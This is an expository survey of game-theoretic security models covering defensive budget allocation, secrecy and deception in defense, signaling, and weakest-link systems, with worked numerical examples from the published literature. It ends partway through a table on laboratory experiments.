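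The defender may also not know the attacker's attitude to risk. Most models assume that the attacker cares only about its average gain, but Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, argue that some attackers, including terrorist groups, prefer safer gambles. A defense that equalizes the attacker's average gain across targets can work badly against them. In the earlier example with three targets, the attacker was indifferent between a 28 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 47 percent chance of gaining 60. A risk-averse attacker chooses the second. The defender loses 40 if an attack on the first target succeeds and 90 if an attack on the second does, so its expected loss is 42.7 instead of 11.4.

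### Attackers who may ignore the defenses

In the models so far, the attacker always responds to the defenses. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, assume that the attacker is strategic with some probability and otherwise strikes each target with a fixed probability that the defender knows. They apply the model to 47 American urban areas, which they value by expected property losses (413 million dollars for New York, 115 million for Chicago, 57 million for San Francisco). The defender's budget is the 675 million dollars that one federal grant program gave those areas in 2004, and the hardening curve is exponential.

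They then compare two mistakes: treating every attacker as strategic and treating every attacker as non-strategic. One case combines the least effective protection, which reduces vulnerability by 1 percent per million dollars, with a non-strategic attacker who is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago.

The first defender protects the six most valuable areas so that the expected loss in each is about 20.9 million. No other area would lose more than that even if undefended, so this is the most the defender can expect to lose to either kind of attacker. The second defender spends everything on New York and Chicago and reduces the expected loss there to 7.5 million. This plan does much better if the attacker is non-strategic, but a strategic attacker will strike undefended San Francisco, where the loss is 57 million.

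If the attacker may be either strategic or non-strategic, a defender who plans for the non-strategic type does better than one who plans for the strategic type only when the probability of a non-strategic attacker exceeds some threshold. In the twelve cases that Shan and Zhuang computed with the 2004 budget, the lowest threshold was 73 percent. When they varied the budget from zero to two billion dollars, the threshold never fell below 58 percent, though they acknowledge that it can drop below 50 in extreme cases. A defender who considers the two types equally likely should therefore usually plan for the strategic one. The comparison also favors the defender who plans for the non-strategic type, because it assumes that this defender knows exactly how such an attacker would choose.

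Some of this robustness comes from the exponential curve. If a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas, the two defenders choose the same allocation, so neither mistake increases the expected loss. On this curve each dollar removes the same share of the remaining expected loss, so a defender facing random attacks also levels the losses. On the curve 1/(1+x), the two allocations differ.

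### Attackers of unknown strength

Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, also treats the attacker's strength as unknown. The probability that an attack succeeds depends on both sides' efforts, as in the contest functions described earlier, and the defender pays for its effort instead of dividing a fixed budget.

A defender should sometimes spend less when the attacker may be more powerful. In Hausken's main example, two identical targets are worth 10 each to the defender, and the attacker's resources are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. As that maximum rises to 2.34, the defender spends more on each target, and beyond 2.34 it spends less. A modest defense is enough against a weak attacker, while additional defense against a very strong one achieves too little to justify its cost. If attacking costs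 three times as much, defense spending peaks when the maximum is 7.01. If the contest is very sensitive to which side makes the greater effort, the defender stops defending altogether once the maximum exceeds 5.35.

Hausken also finds that the "too secure" effect is less general than Bier's model suggests. He plots the combinations of defensive effort that leave the defender equally well off. Near the point where one target has no defense, these curves usually slope upward, which indicates that one target is too secure, but they slope downward if one target has a low value or is expensive to defend. He attributes the difference from Bier's result to how he models the attacker's resources and effort. Subtracting the cost of defense from the defender's payoff also contributes, because it makes a curve slope downward wherever more effort on either target costs more than it saves. Bier's claim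 was about reductions in vulnerability that cost nothing, and Hausken's examples are mostly consistent with it.

### What better information is worth

The two-target model can show how much a defender would gain from knowing the attacker's values. The losses are still 1 and 5, the curve is still exponential, and the attacker's values are still uniformly distributed. A defender who learned those values before spending could make the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, as in Powell's game, and steer the attack to whichever target would hurt the defender less.

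| Budget | Expected loss when hedging | Expected loss when the defender knows the attacker's values | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

At a budget of 2, perfect information cuts the expected loss by 43 percent. A defender without it would need a budget of about 3.1 to do as well. This may be why Bier repeats the statistician David Banks's suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks. Both figures are upper limits, because real intelligence is partial and sometimes wrong. Knowing where the attack will fall does not help a defender who has no money, or one who has enough to make both targets safe.

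Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, find the same rise and fall in a different model. Their attacker also chooses how much effort to make. A non-strategic attacker picks its target without regard to the defenses but still adjusts its effort to them. They distinguish between learning whether the attacker is strategic and learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. Either piece of information is worthless if the defender would have chosen the same allocation without it.

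In the numerical examples with two targets, learning whether the attacker is strategic is generally more valuable than learning the attacker's preferences. The defender should spread its money against a strategic attacker and concentrate it against a non-strategic one, so a wrong guess leads to large losses. The advantage disappears when one target is worth far more than the other. The comparison somewhat favors learning whether the attacker is strategic, because the strategic attacker is assumed to share the defender's values. Learning about preferences can therefore help only against the non-strategic attacker, which is half the cases in the examples.

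Nikoofal and Gümüs use the September 11, 2001 attacks to justify modeling a non-strategic attacker, because New York and Boston were among the top recipients of federal security grants between 2000 and 2008. This is weak evidence that the hijackers ignored defenses, since most of that period came after the attacks and the grants may have been a response to them.

In Wang and Bier's model, the defender revises its beliefs about the attacker's weights and the unobserved attribute after each actual or attempted attack. A failed attempt can therefore be useful to the defender, provided the same attacker, or one with similar aims, will strike again.

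### Can the attacker strike only once?

Every result about steering the attacker assumes that the attacker must choose among targets. Hausken defends this assumption by arguing that if only the World Trade Center had been attacked on September 11, 2001, the Pentagon would have been much harder to hit with an airliner the next day. He treats the actual simultaneous attacks as one strike on a single collection of targets. This keeps the model consistent but requires the defender to know in advance which targets the attacker would group together.

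Hausken also concedes that an attacker in his model would prefer to strike every target if it could. Suppose two equally valuable targets each have a defense of 1, and the attacker has 2 units of effort. If it puts both units into one target, it succeeds with probability 2/3. If it puts one unit into each, it succeeds at each with probability 1/2 and destroys one target on average. The limit of one strike must therefore come from outside the contest, either from the difficulty of coordinating several attacks or from the likelihood of capture after the first. Both reasons are weaker in computer security, where, as Nikoofal and Gümüs note, attackers may probe a system repeatedly before they succeed.

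This limit matters in the "too secure" example. If the attacker strikes both targets, the expected loss is p + 2.5, where p is the vulnerability of the less valuable target. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 then increases the expected loss by 0.40, whereas it reduces the loss by 0.76 if the attacker can strike only once. Raising p still reduces the loss on average as long as the chance of a double strike is below about 66 percent.

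The best p falls as a double strike becomes more likely. It is 0.79 if the attacker can never strike both targets, 0.71 if the chance of a double strike is 20 percent, and 0.5 if the chance is 60 percent. Above about 71 percent, the best p is zero, and the cheaper target can no longer be too secure. Information about the attacker's preferences becomes less valuable in the same way.

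## Should defenses be public or secret?

A defender often has some control over what an attacker learns. Barriers and other large construction projects are hard to conceal, but plans for a short event are harder to observe in advance. Bier points out that the event's organizers can announce their precautions or try to hide them.

In Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model, the defender prefers to have its allocation known, because publicity leaves it at least as well off as secrecy. It could publish the best plan it would follow in secret and lose the same amount, since the attacker has already anticipated that plan in equilibrium and would not change where it strikes. By moving first and publicly, the defender can also choose any other plan, and one of them may steer the attacker toward a target that matters less.

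How much it gains depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. The table compares three versions of the two-target game, all with a budget of 2 and the exponential hardening curve.

| Game | Expected loss if the division is secret | Expected loss if it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides value the port at 10 and the monument at 5 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| The defender would lose 1 or 5 and does not know the attacker's values | 0.73 | 0.70 |
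| The defender would lose 10 at the port and 5 at the monument; the attacker would gain 4 and 8 | 2.08 | 1.30 |

In the third game, described earlier, the defender reverses the minmax allocation and draws the attacker to the monument. If the defender spends in secret, it divides its money in almost the same way, but the attacker strikes the port one time in five. If the attacker always struck the monument, the defender would be tempted to secretly move the port's money there, and the attacker, expecting this, would strike the port instead. A defender whose spending is public cannot move money secretly, so the attacker has no reason to expect it.

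This gain depends on the attacker reading the defenses correctly. The public plan makes the monument only slightly more attractive than the port, and the defender would lose 5.20 if the attacker misjudged the difference and struck the port. If that happened more than one time in five, the defender would do better to keep the defenses secret.

The argument also assumes that the defender spends sensibly. Bier notes that a defender who has protected low-value assets and left valuable ones exposed might well prefer secrecy. Suppose that in the first game the defender spent both units of money on the monument for political reasons. An attacker who can see this strikes the port, and the defender loses 10. If the allocation is secret and the attacker expects a sensible division, the attacker is equally likely to strike either target, and the expected loss is about 5.3.

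The model also assumes that resources are divisible, that returns to spending diminish, and that the attacker knows everything about the targets that the defender knows. Secrecy becomes valuable when any of these assumptions fails.

### Guards and the hidden draw

Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 3 and 1 to both sides and stops any attack where she stands. If she has a fixed post that the attacker can see, her best post is the first target, and the attacker takes 1 from the second. If she instead guards the first target on 75 percent of days and the second on the rest, an attacker who knows only those odds expects 0.75 from either target (3 × 0.25 or 1 × 0.75).

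| Guard's schedule | What the attacker knows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the first target | Her post | 1 |
| 75 percent at the first, 25 percent at the second | Her post on the day | 1.50 |
| 75 percent at the first, 25 percent at the second | The odds only | 0.75 |

If the attacker can see where the guard is posted each day, randomizing is worse than always guarding the more valuable target, because that target is unguarded one day in four. The defender therefore has to hide each day's post. It doesn't have to hide the odds, because these odds make both targets equally attractive and an attacker gains nothing by learning them.

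Bier makes the same point about air marshals. If a government could put a fraction of a marshal on every flight, and protection had diminishing returns, it might do best to spread marshals evenly and disclose that it had done so. If it could afford a marshal on every flight, marshals who carried their weapons openly might deter attackers better than disguised ones. Because it can do neither, it keeps secret which flights have a marshal.

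She adds that indivisibility is only one reason randomizing can help. It can help wherever the hardening curve is not convex, as with a fence that has no effect until it is complete. But a fence is fixed and visible to the attacker, so a defender who chose its site at random would end up in the second row of the table. Randomizing suits defenses that move or that the defender can conceal.

The security games introduced earlier follow this rule. According to *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have used them. Attacks on any one airport or harbor are so rare that no one can count how many the schedules have prevented.

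### When spending points to the weak spot

A government usually knows more than its enemies about which of its sites would be easiest to damage. If it spends most on its weakest sites, an attacker who sees the spending learns which sites those are. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, treats this as a signaling game, in which one side's visible action may reveal what it privately knows.

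Suppose two sites are each worth 100 to both the attacker and the defender. An attack succeeds 60 percent of the time at one and 40 percent at the other, and only the defender knows which is which. The defender has one unit of money, which can lower the success rate at either site by 10 percentage points. If the defender always spends the whole unit on the weaker site, the success rates become 50 and 40 percent. The attacker sees where the money went, infers that this is the weaker site, attacks it and expects to gain 50. If the defender splits the unit evenly, the success rates become 55 and 35 percent, but the attacker cannot tell the sites apart and expects to gain 45.

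The defender can't improve on this by bluffing. If attackers always struck the better-funded site, the defender would fund the stronger one, and attackers would stop treating higher funding as a reason to strike. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes each site with equal probability however the budget is divided, so the defender's average loss is always 45.

Powell finds that the defender generally allocates its money the same way regardless of how vulnerable each site is, provided that an extra dollar does no more to protect the more vulnerable sites than the others. This is called pooling, and it happens because hiding the weak sites matters more to the defender than strengthening them. Someone who saw only the budget could not tell whether the defender knew where its weaknesses were.

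The result can reverse when the weak site is easier to improve. Suppose a unit of money takes 30 points off the weaker site and 10 off the stronger one. An even split now leaves them at 45 and 35 percent, an average loss of 40. Putting three quarters of the money on the weaker site brings both down to 37.5 percent. The attacker can infer which site was weaker, but gains nothing from knowing because the two are now equally vulnerable.

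### Hiding the size of the force

The defender may also know more about its own strength than the attacker does. In the standard security game, a defender does at least as well by publicly committing to its odds of guarding each target, so it should announce them and welcome surveillance. Real security forces, however, mix uniformed officers with plainclothes ones. *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, describes this conflict between theory and practice and suggests that a public commitment also reveals how many officers there are.

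*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* models secrecy as a disguised-resource game. The defender has more resources on some days than on others. It can show all of them or hide some, such as a patrol car, but it cannot display resources it does not have.

In their example a police station protects three districts. A successful attack costs 12 in district A, 12 in district B and 2 in district C, and the attacker gains the same amounts. The station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. If it always reveals its strength and its odds, it does as follows:

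- With one unit, it covers A and B half the time each and leaves C alone. The expected loss is 6.
- With two units, it covers A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. All three districts are then equally attractive, and the expected loss is 1.5.

Now suppose the station disguises the second unit whenever it has one. The attacker always sees one unit and cannot tell which kind of day it is. On two-unit days the station puts one unit in A and the other in B, so an attack on either fails. The attacker still attacks A or B, because it expects to gain 3 there, the average of 6 and 0, and could take only 2 from C. The station still loses 6 on one-unit days but nothing on two-unit days, so its average loss falls from 3.75 to 3.

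An attacker that knew the station had two units would strike C, so the disguise works only if the attacker believes that one-unit days are common enough to make A and B worth trying. If the station had two units on more than two thirds of days, an attacker who saw one unit would expect less than 2 from A or B, and the station could no longer leave C uncovered.

Public commitment is better for the defender when the two sides' interests are less directly opposed. Guo and colleagues change the example so that the police gain 8 if they catch an attacker in C, perhaps because an arrest there is especially useful. On days with two visible units, the attacker is indifferent among the districts, and these games usually assume that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is best for the defender, which here is C. The police gain 0.5 on those days instead of breaking even, so their average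 loss is 2.75 with visible units, compared with 3 with disguised ones.

Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game disguise never does worse than public commitment, however many units the defender has that day. Publicity gives the defender no advantage in such a game, and an attacker who cannot tell strong days from weak ones cannot tailor a response to each. They also show that when the defender's strength varies only a little, so that the attacker would consider the same districts every day, there is an equilibrium in which disguise does no better than commitment. In their computed examples, commitment becomes the better choice after a fairly small departure from the zero-sum case. They take the zero-sum result as support for plainclothes police, because many researchers regard security problems as roughly zero-sum. That inference is weaker than the theorem, because if a small departure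 from zero-sum is enough to reverse the advice, a police force would need to know the attacker's aims rather well before following it.

The comparison also tests disguise against only one kind of openness, telling the attacker how many units the station has today. The station could instead publish its long-run odds, saying that A and B each have a patrol on 75 percent of days, without saying which days are the strong ones. The attacker would again expect 3. In a zero-sum game, then, the station can make the odds public but should hide the number of units along with the day's draw.

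### Telling the attacker part of the truth

Rabinovich and colleagues study partial disclosure. Their defender privately learns something each day and commits in advance to a rule for what it will say. The attacker knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from each message. In a zero-sum game the defender gains nothing from this, because the attacker could ignore the message and do as well as before. The defender also gains nothing by hinting at where the guards are if that is its only private information.

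Outside those cases the gain can be very large. In their example, a ranger protects two rhinos. Each day the rhinos graze either on two lowland pastures or on two mountain pastures, with one rhino on each pasture. The ranger knows from radio tags which pair they are using and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 by killing an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her, loses 0.5 on a wasted trip, and can choose to stay home. The sanctuary loses 10 for each dead rhino.

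Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 51 percent of days, and the ranger guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. A trip to a lowland pasture gains the poacher an average of 0.51 × 0.5 from days when the rhinos are there and loses her 0.49 × 0.5 from days when they are not. The net gain is 0.01, so she goes, and the sanctuary loses about 2.5 a day. Now suppose that on two days in every hundred the ranger truthfully announces that the rhinos are in the lowlands, and says nothing on the other 98. On those 98 days the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to break even and, by the same convention as before, stays home. She attacks only on the two announced days, and the average loss drops to 0.10 a day.

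The closer the rhinos' habits are to an even split, the fewer announcements the ranger needs, so the ratio between the two losses has no upper limit. The effect is this large because the payoffs make the poacher almost indifferent between going out and staying home. The example also needs a poacher who trusts the ranger to follow the rule. Rabinovich and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the sanctuary's records are public, so the poacher can check afterward whether the ranger followed it.

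A defender who can deter the attacker has a reason to advertise strength, whereas the police station gained by looking weak. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies this in a variant of the Blotto game in which each side's forces need to match its budget only on average. One side has either a large or a small force and sends a signal about it. The opponent then decides how much force to buy, and may buy none.

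Suppose the prizes are worth 1 in total, one side is equally likely to have a force of 1.2 (a strong day) or 0.5 (a weak day), and each unit of force costs its opponent 0.5. An opponent who hears nothing buys some force and fights. The first side's best signaling rule is to claim strength on every strong day and on 40 percent of weak days. An opponent who hears the claim then expects to face an average force of 1.0, which is just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. The first side makes the claim on 70 percent of days, and the opponent doesn't fight on those days. If the first side claimed strength on more than 40 percent of weak days, the opponent would discount the claim and fight.

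With other parameters, signaling can almost double the first side's payoff. Like the ranger, that side must be able to commit to its rule, because on any weak day it would rather claim to be strong.

Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, find that the owner of a well-protected computer system can also deter attackers who want money by showing how good its protection is, because these attackers tend to put their effort into less-protected systems, other things being equal. Such signals would attract the hackers mentioned earlier, who prefer well-defended systems.

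### Decoys and false signals

Deception goes beyond withholding information, because the defender tries to make the attacker believe something untrue. Bier's example is the honeypot, a worthless computer that its owner has made to look valuable. A honeypot works because a thief who wants proprietary information may not know which computer holds it. Bier's model, however, assumes that the attacker knows exactly what each target is worth.

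If a real machine stands among d identical decoys, an attacker who can strike once hits it with probability 1/(1+d). This is the reciprocal hardening curve with decoys in place of money, so decoys are attractive when a copy is much cheaper than a comparable improvement in security. An attacker who can strike k machines hits the real one with probability k/(1+d), and decoys offer no protection if the attacker can easily tell them from real machines.

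Some attackers want to damage what the defender values most and try to infer what that is from what the defender protects. Bier suggests that a defender facing them might hide its defenses to avoid revealing its priorities, or spend money guarding things it does not care about. The second option spends part of the budget on targets that need no protection, so it helps only if the attacker does draw conclusions from the defenses.

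In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) mention models of the Normandy landings in which the Allies move first and mislead the Germans by committing resources to places they do not intend to attack. They also criticize a model of missile defense in which the attacker does not know that defenses can be hidden. An attacker who did know would be suspicious of an apparent gap, and a useful theory of deception has to allow for that.

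Their own model runs over several periods. In each period, the defender spends either on patrols, which work well but only for that period, or on a barrier, which works less well at first but partly lasts into later periods. The defender then tells the truth about its choice, says nothing, or lies. The attacker does not know which of two types of defender it faces. The types may differ in their costs, in the value of what they protect, or in how well barriers work for them. The attacker decides whether to attack after receiving the defender's signal. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1+e), where e is the total defense in effect.

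To see how a lie can help, suppose a patrol adds 1.5 to the defense, a new barrier adds 1, and half of a barrier's effect carries over to the next period. Attacking costs the attacker 45 percent of what it would gain by succeeding, so it attacks only if its chance of success is above 45 percent. Patrols are cheaper for one type of defender and barriers for the other.

| Defender | Attacker's chance in period 1 | Attacker's chance in period 2 |
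|---|---|---|
| Patrols in both periods | 40% | 40% |
| Barriers in both periods | 50% | 40% |

If the defender admits that it is building a barrier, the attacker strikes in the first period. If it claims to have patrols instead, the attacker cannot tell it from a defender who really has them. As long as the attacker thinks patrols are more likely than a barrier, it estimates its chance of success at below 45 percent and stays away. By the second period the attacker has seen the barrier, but the defense is strong enough that the defender no longer needs the lie.

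The model assumes that truthful disclosure costs less than secrecy or deception, so a defender who conceals or lies does so for strategic reasons, not to save money. Some defenders still strictly prefer secrecy or deception in Zhuang and colleagues' numerical examples. They gain by resembling a type of defender that interests attackers less, perhaps because it has less to lose or better defenses, or by distinguishing themselves from a type that interests attackers more.

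How long a deception can last depends on what the attacker finds out afterward. If the attacker sees each period's real defenses at the start of the next, it can compare them with the signal, and the defender can deceive it only once. If the defenses stay hidden, the deception can last longer. The attacker also learns from its own attacks, but slowly. If it starts out thinking the two types in the table are equally likely, a successful attack in the first period raises its belief that it faces the barrier-builder from 50 to only about 56 percent.

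All of this depends on the defender knowing something that the attacker does not. Zhuang and colleagues cite an earlier paper, Zhuang and Bier's *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (2011), as showing that a defender with no private information should always tell the truth if truth is the cheapest option. Their own results are also less general than the argument for publicity. The model has no general solution, so they solve particular cases by computer, with two types of defender, a choice between two kinds of spending, and no randomized strategies. These cases show that lying can benefit the defender, but not how often it would.

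## What if one breach is enough to lose everything?

In the games so far, an attacker who destroyed the monument left the port standing, but in many systems one breach is enough to defeat the whole defense. A pipeline stops if someone cuts it anywhere, and a burglar needs only one unlocked window. Engineers call this a series system, which works only if every part works. A parallel system fails only if every part fails, like a hospital with three power supplies, any one of which is enough. Economists call the two cases weakest link and best shot. Jack Hirshleifer coined these terms in 1983, illustrating weakest link with an island whose lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected from floods. His islanders each built their own stretch of dike, whereas here one defender protects every part.

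Politics can turn separate targets into a series system. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, observe that the public may judge a government by whether it stops every attack, and cite research finding that cabinets are more likely to change after a terrorist attack. The Irish Republican Army said "We only have to be lucky once" in its statement after it bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton and failed to kill her.

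### How small vulnerabilities add up

Suppose an attacker strikes all n parts of a series system, and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. If part i has vulnerability pᵢ, the system holds only if every attack fails, so the probability of a breach is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

| Number of parts | Chance that the system holds if each part is 99% secure | Vulnerability allowed per part if the system is to hold 99% of the time |
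|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.010% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.002% |

An attacker with only one strike would choose the most vulnerable part, and the breach probability would stay at 1 percent however many parts there were. The number of parts matters because the attacker can try them all. Fifty independent attempts on a single part would give the same breach probability as one attempt on each of fifty parts, which is a concern with attackers that can easily repeat their attempts, such as AI systems running many copies.

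The vulnerability of a parallel system is the product of its components' vulnerabilities. If the hospital's three power supplies are each 10 percent vulnerable, an attacker who strikes all three has a 0.1 percent chance of cutting off the power. If the hospital needed all three supplies, the chance would be 27.1 percent.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that fifty doors have the same make of lock, and there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker knows how to open it. The attacker can then open either every door or none, so the breach probability is 1 percent instead of 39.5. A shared weakness does less harm than separate ones in a series system, but more harm in a parallel system, where three power supplies with the same flaw fail together 10 percent of the time.

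### The value of a part and the value of the system

In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) combined game theory with reliability analysis, the engineering study of how systems fail. They distinguished the defender's loss when a part fails from its loss when the whole system fails.

Suppose a pump is worth 3, a valve is worth 1, and the service they provide together is worth 10. If they are in series, the defender loses 13 when a strike on the pump succeeds and 11 when a strike on the valve does. With a budget of 2, the exponential hardening curve, and an attacker who has one strike and shares the defender's values, the minmax allocation is 1.08 for the pump and 0.92 for the valve. If they are in parallel, one strike can't stop the service, so only the parts' own values matter and the allocation is 1.55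 for the pump and 0.45 for the valve. A series system gives the defender a reason to protect all its parts about equally, including those worth little on their own.

In *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, Hausken (2007) writes that this early work took the probability of an attack as given. His framework lets the attackers choose how much effort to direct at each part.

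### When effort buys a share of the odds

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win on only one. Each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total effort there, as in the simplest contest function described earlier. Both sides choose their effort simultaneously and cannot recover it, whether they win or lose. The intact system is worth v to the defender, and a breach is worth w to the attacker.

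Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the equilibrium and prove it is the only one. If v is at least (n − 1)w, both sides spread their effort evenly over the parts, and the defender puts v/w times as much into each part as the attacker. The defender therefore holds each part with probability v/(v + w) and the whole system with probability (v/(v + w))ⁿ.

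Suppose v is 200, w is 40 and there are four parts. The defender spends 16.1 on each part and the attacker spends 3.2. Each part holds five times out of six, so the whole system holds 48 percent of the time, which is worth 96 to the defender on average. The defender spends a sixth of that on each part, or two thirds on all four, which leaves a net gain of 32.

With six parts, protection would cost as much as it was worth. With more than six, the defender sometimes spends nothing and lets the attacker win. It can't do this every time, because an attacker who expected no resistance would make almost no effort, and defending would be worthwhile again. With ten parts, it defends about 56 percent of the time. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's net gain falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if it has an advantage on each.

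The attacker strikes every part because each contest has diminishing returns. In the example with four parts, it spends about 12.9 in total across them and succeeds 52 percent of the time. If it put all of that into one part, it would succeed 44 percent of the time.

### When the larger force always wins

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) changes one assumption, and the attacker behaves differently as a result. The larger force now wins each part for certain, as in the Colonel Blotto game, and ties go to the defender. Both sides again have to randomize. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one part of a series system, and each part has some chance of being attacked.

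In this equilibrium, the attacker strikes only one part because the defender draws one random amount and puts that same amount on every part. A force that would lose at one part would lose at all of them, so a second strike uses more resources without improving the attacker's chances. If the defender drew a separate amount for each part, the attacker could improve its chances by striking more than one. Suppose the amounts are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the attacker sends 0.5 to each of two parts. It succeeds 50 percent of the time against a single draw and 75 percent of the time against separate draws.

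The outcome depends on the attacker's relative strength, α = nw/v. If α is below 1, the attacker stays away with probability 1 − α, the defender's net gain is v − nw, and the system holds with probability 1 − α/2. If α is above 1, the attacker always strikes, the defender spends nothing with probability 1 − 1/α and has a net gain of zero, and the system holds with probability 1/(2α).

The next table compares the two models when the defender values the system five times as much as the attacker values a breach.

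| Parts | Effort buys a share of the odds: chance of holding | Defender's net gain, as a share of v | Larger force wins: chance of holding | Defender's net gain, as a share of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 46% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 48% | 16% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 10 | 19% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 50 | 4% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The models differ on whether the attacker strikes one part or all of them, but they give similar results for how quickly the defender's position worsens as parts are added. An attacker who strikes only one part is therefore not necessarily less dangerous, because the defender still has to protect every part.

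Secrecy doesn't change the defender's net gain when the larger force always wins and α is below 1. With v at 200, w at 40 and four parts, a defender who openly put 40 on every part would spend 160 and deter all attacks, since beating 40 would cost the attacker more than the prize is worth. The defender's net gain would be 40. In the simultaneous game, it spends 80 on average and holds the system 60 percent of the time, which also gives 40. A defender who cared about avoiding breaches beyond their average cost would prefer the open defense.

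### Attackers with more than one weapon

Arce and colleagues extend the model to an attacker who can buy both conventional force in any amount and indivisible units that deliver more force per dollar. They have suicide attackers in mind but note that other indivisible weapons would also fit the model. Each unit costs c and delivers a force of S, which is greater than c.

The attacker would never spend more than w, so its relative strength now depends on how much force w can buy. Suppose w is 10 and each operative costs c = 4 and delivers a force of S = 6. Two operatives cost 8 and deliver 12, and the remaining 2 buys conventional force, for a total of 14. If the system has four parts and is worth 100 to the defender, α and the probability of an attack both rise from 0.40 to 0.56, and the defender's net gain falls from 60 to 44. With eight parts, α rises from 0.80 to 1.12 and the net gain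 falls from 20 to zero.

The attacker still strikes at most one part, and it keeps using conventional force some of the time. In this example, 71 percent of its attacks involve at least one operative. Arce and colleagues use the result to argue that when α is below 1, more frequent and deadlier attacks are a sign that a terrorist group has become stronger, not that it is desperate, as is commonly believed.

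### Fixed budgets and General Lotto games

The defender in these contests can spend as much as it likes. In General Lotto games, each side's average spending must instead stay within a budget. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, start from an established result for the weakest-link version. If the defender's budget is X, the attacker's is Y and there are n parts, the system holds with the same probability as in Kovenock and Roberson's model, except that α is nY/X.

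| Defender's budget as a multiple of the attacker's | 1 part | 10 parts | 50 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 95% | 75% | 50% |

Multiplying the number of parts by ten hurts the defender as much as cutting its budget by 90 percent. The defender needs 2,500 times the attacker's budget to hold a 50-part system 99 percent of the time.

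The defender gets its guarantee by dividing its budget among the parts and then multiplying every part's share by the same random number between 0 and 2. Each part's defense is then equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its average, so a force equal to the average beats it half the time, and a force of a tenth of the average beats it 5 percent of the time. The attacker's total chance of success can't exceed the sum of its chances at the separate parts, which is at most α/2.

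This strategy fails when the attacker is much stronger. If α is 5, an attacker that sends its average force to one part brings five times the average defense there, which is more than the defender ever deploys at that part. The defender does better to leave the system undefended on four occasions out of five and use five times its usual force on the fifth. It then holds the system half of the times that it defends, or 10 percent overall. Giving up saves force for other occasions, whereas in Clark and Konrad's model it saves money that the defender can keep. It therefore makes sense here only if there will be other occasions and losing on one doesn't end the contest.

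Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's own contribution concerns a defender with several kinds of resource, some of which work against more than one type of attack. The parts are now types of attack on one system, such as phishing or ransomware, and the attacker has a separate budget for each. Each type has a ratio of the attacker's average force to the effective defense against it, and α is the sum of these ratios. The defender looks for the allocation of resources that minimizes α.

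In their numerical illustration, the attacker has a budget of 3 for the first type of attack and 1 for the second. The defender has 2 units of a specialist resource that works only against the first type, and 4 units of a general resource that works fully against the second and 80 percent as well against the first. If the defender used the general resource only against the second type, α would be 1.75 and the system would hold 29 percent of the time. The best plan uses about 45 percent of the general resource against the first type, which lowers α to 1.33 and raises the chance of holding to 38 percent.

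They prove that this value is exact for two types of attack. For more than two types, they prove only an upper and a lower bound on the defender's chance. In a randomly generated case with five types, the bounds differed by at most 0.00000003 across the defender budgets they tried. This suggests that the formula is exact in general but doesn't prove it.

### Laboratory tests

Kovenock and colleagues tested both contest models on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Pairs of students played attacker and defender over four targets. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and winning at least one was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. In some sessions, a player's chance of winning a target equaled their share of the tokens placed on it. In others, the player who placed more tokens won. Each student played 20 rounds at each of the two attacker prizes, switched roles halfway through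 and met a randomly chosen opponent every round. Students forfeited every token they allocated and earned about 25 dollars on average.

Each cell gives the prediction first and then the result.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins | Defender's average spending per target | Attacker strikes one target or none | Defender covers all four targets |
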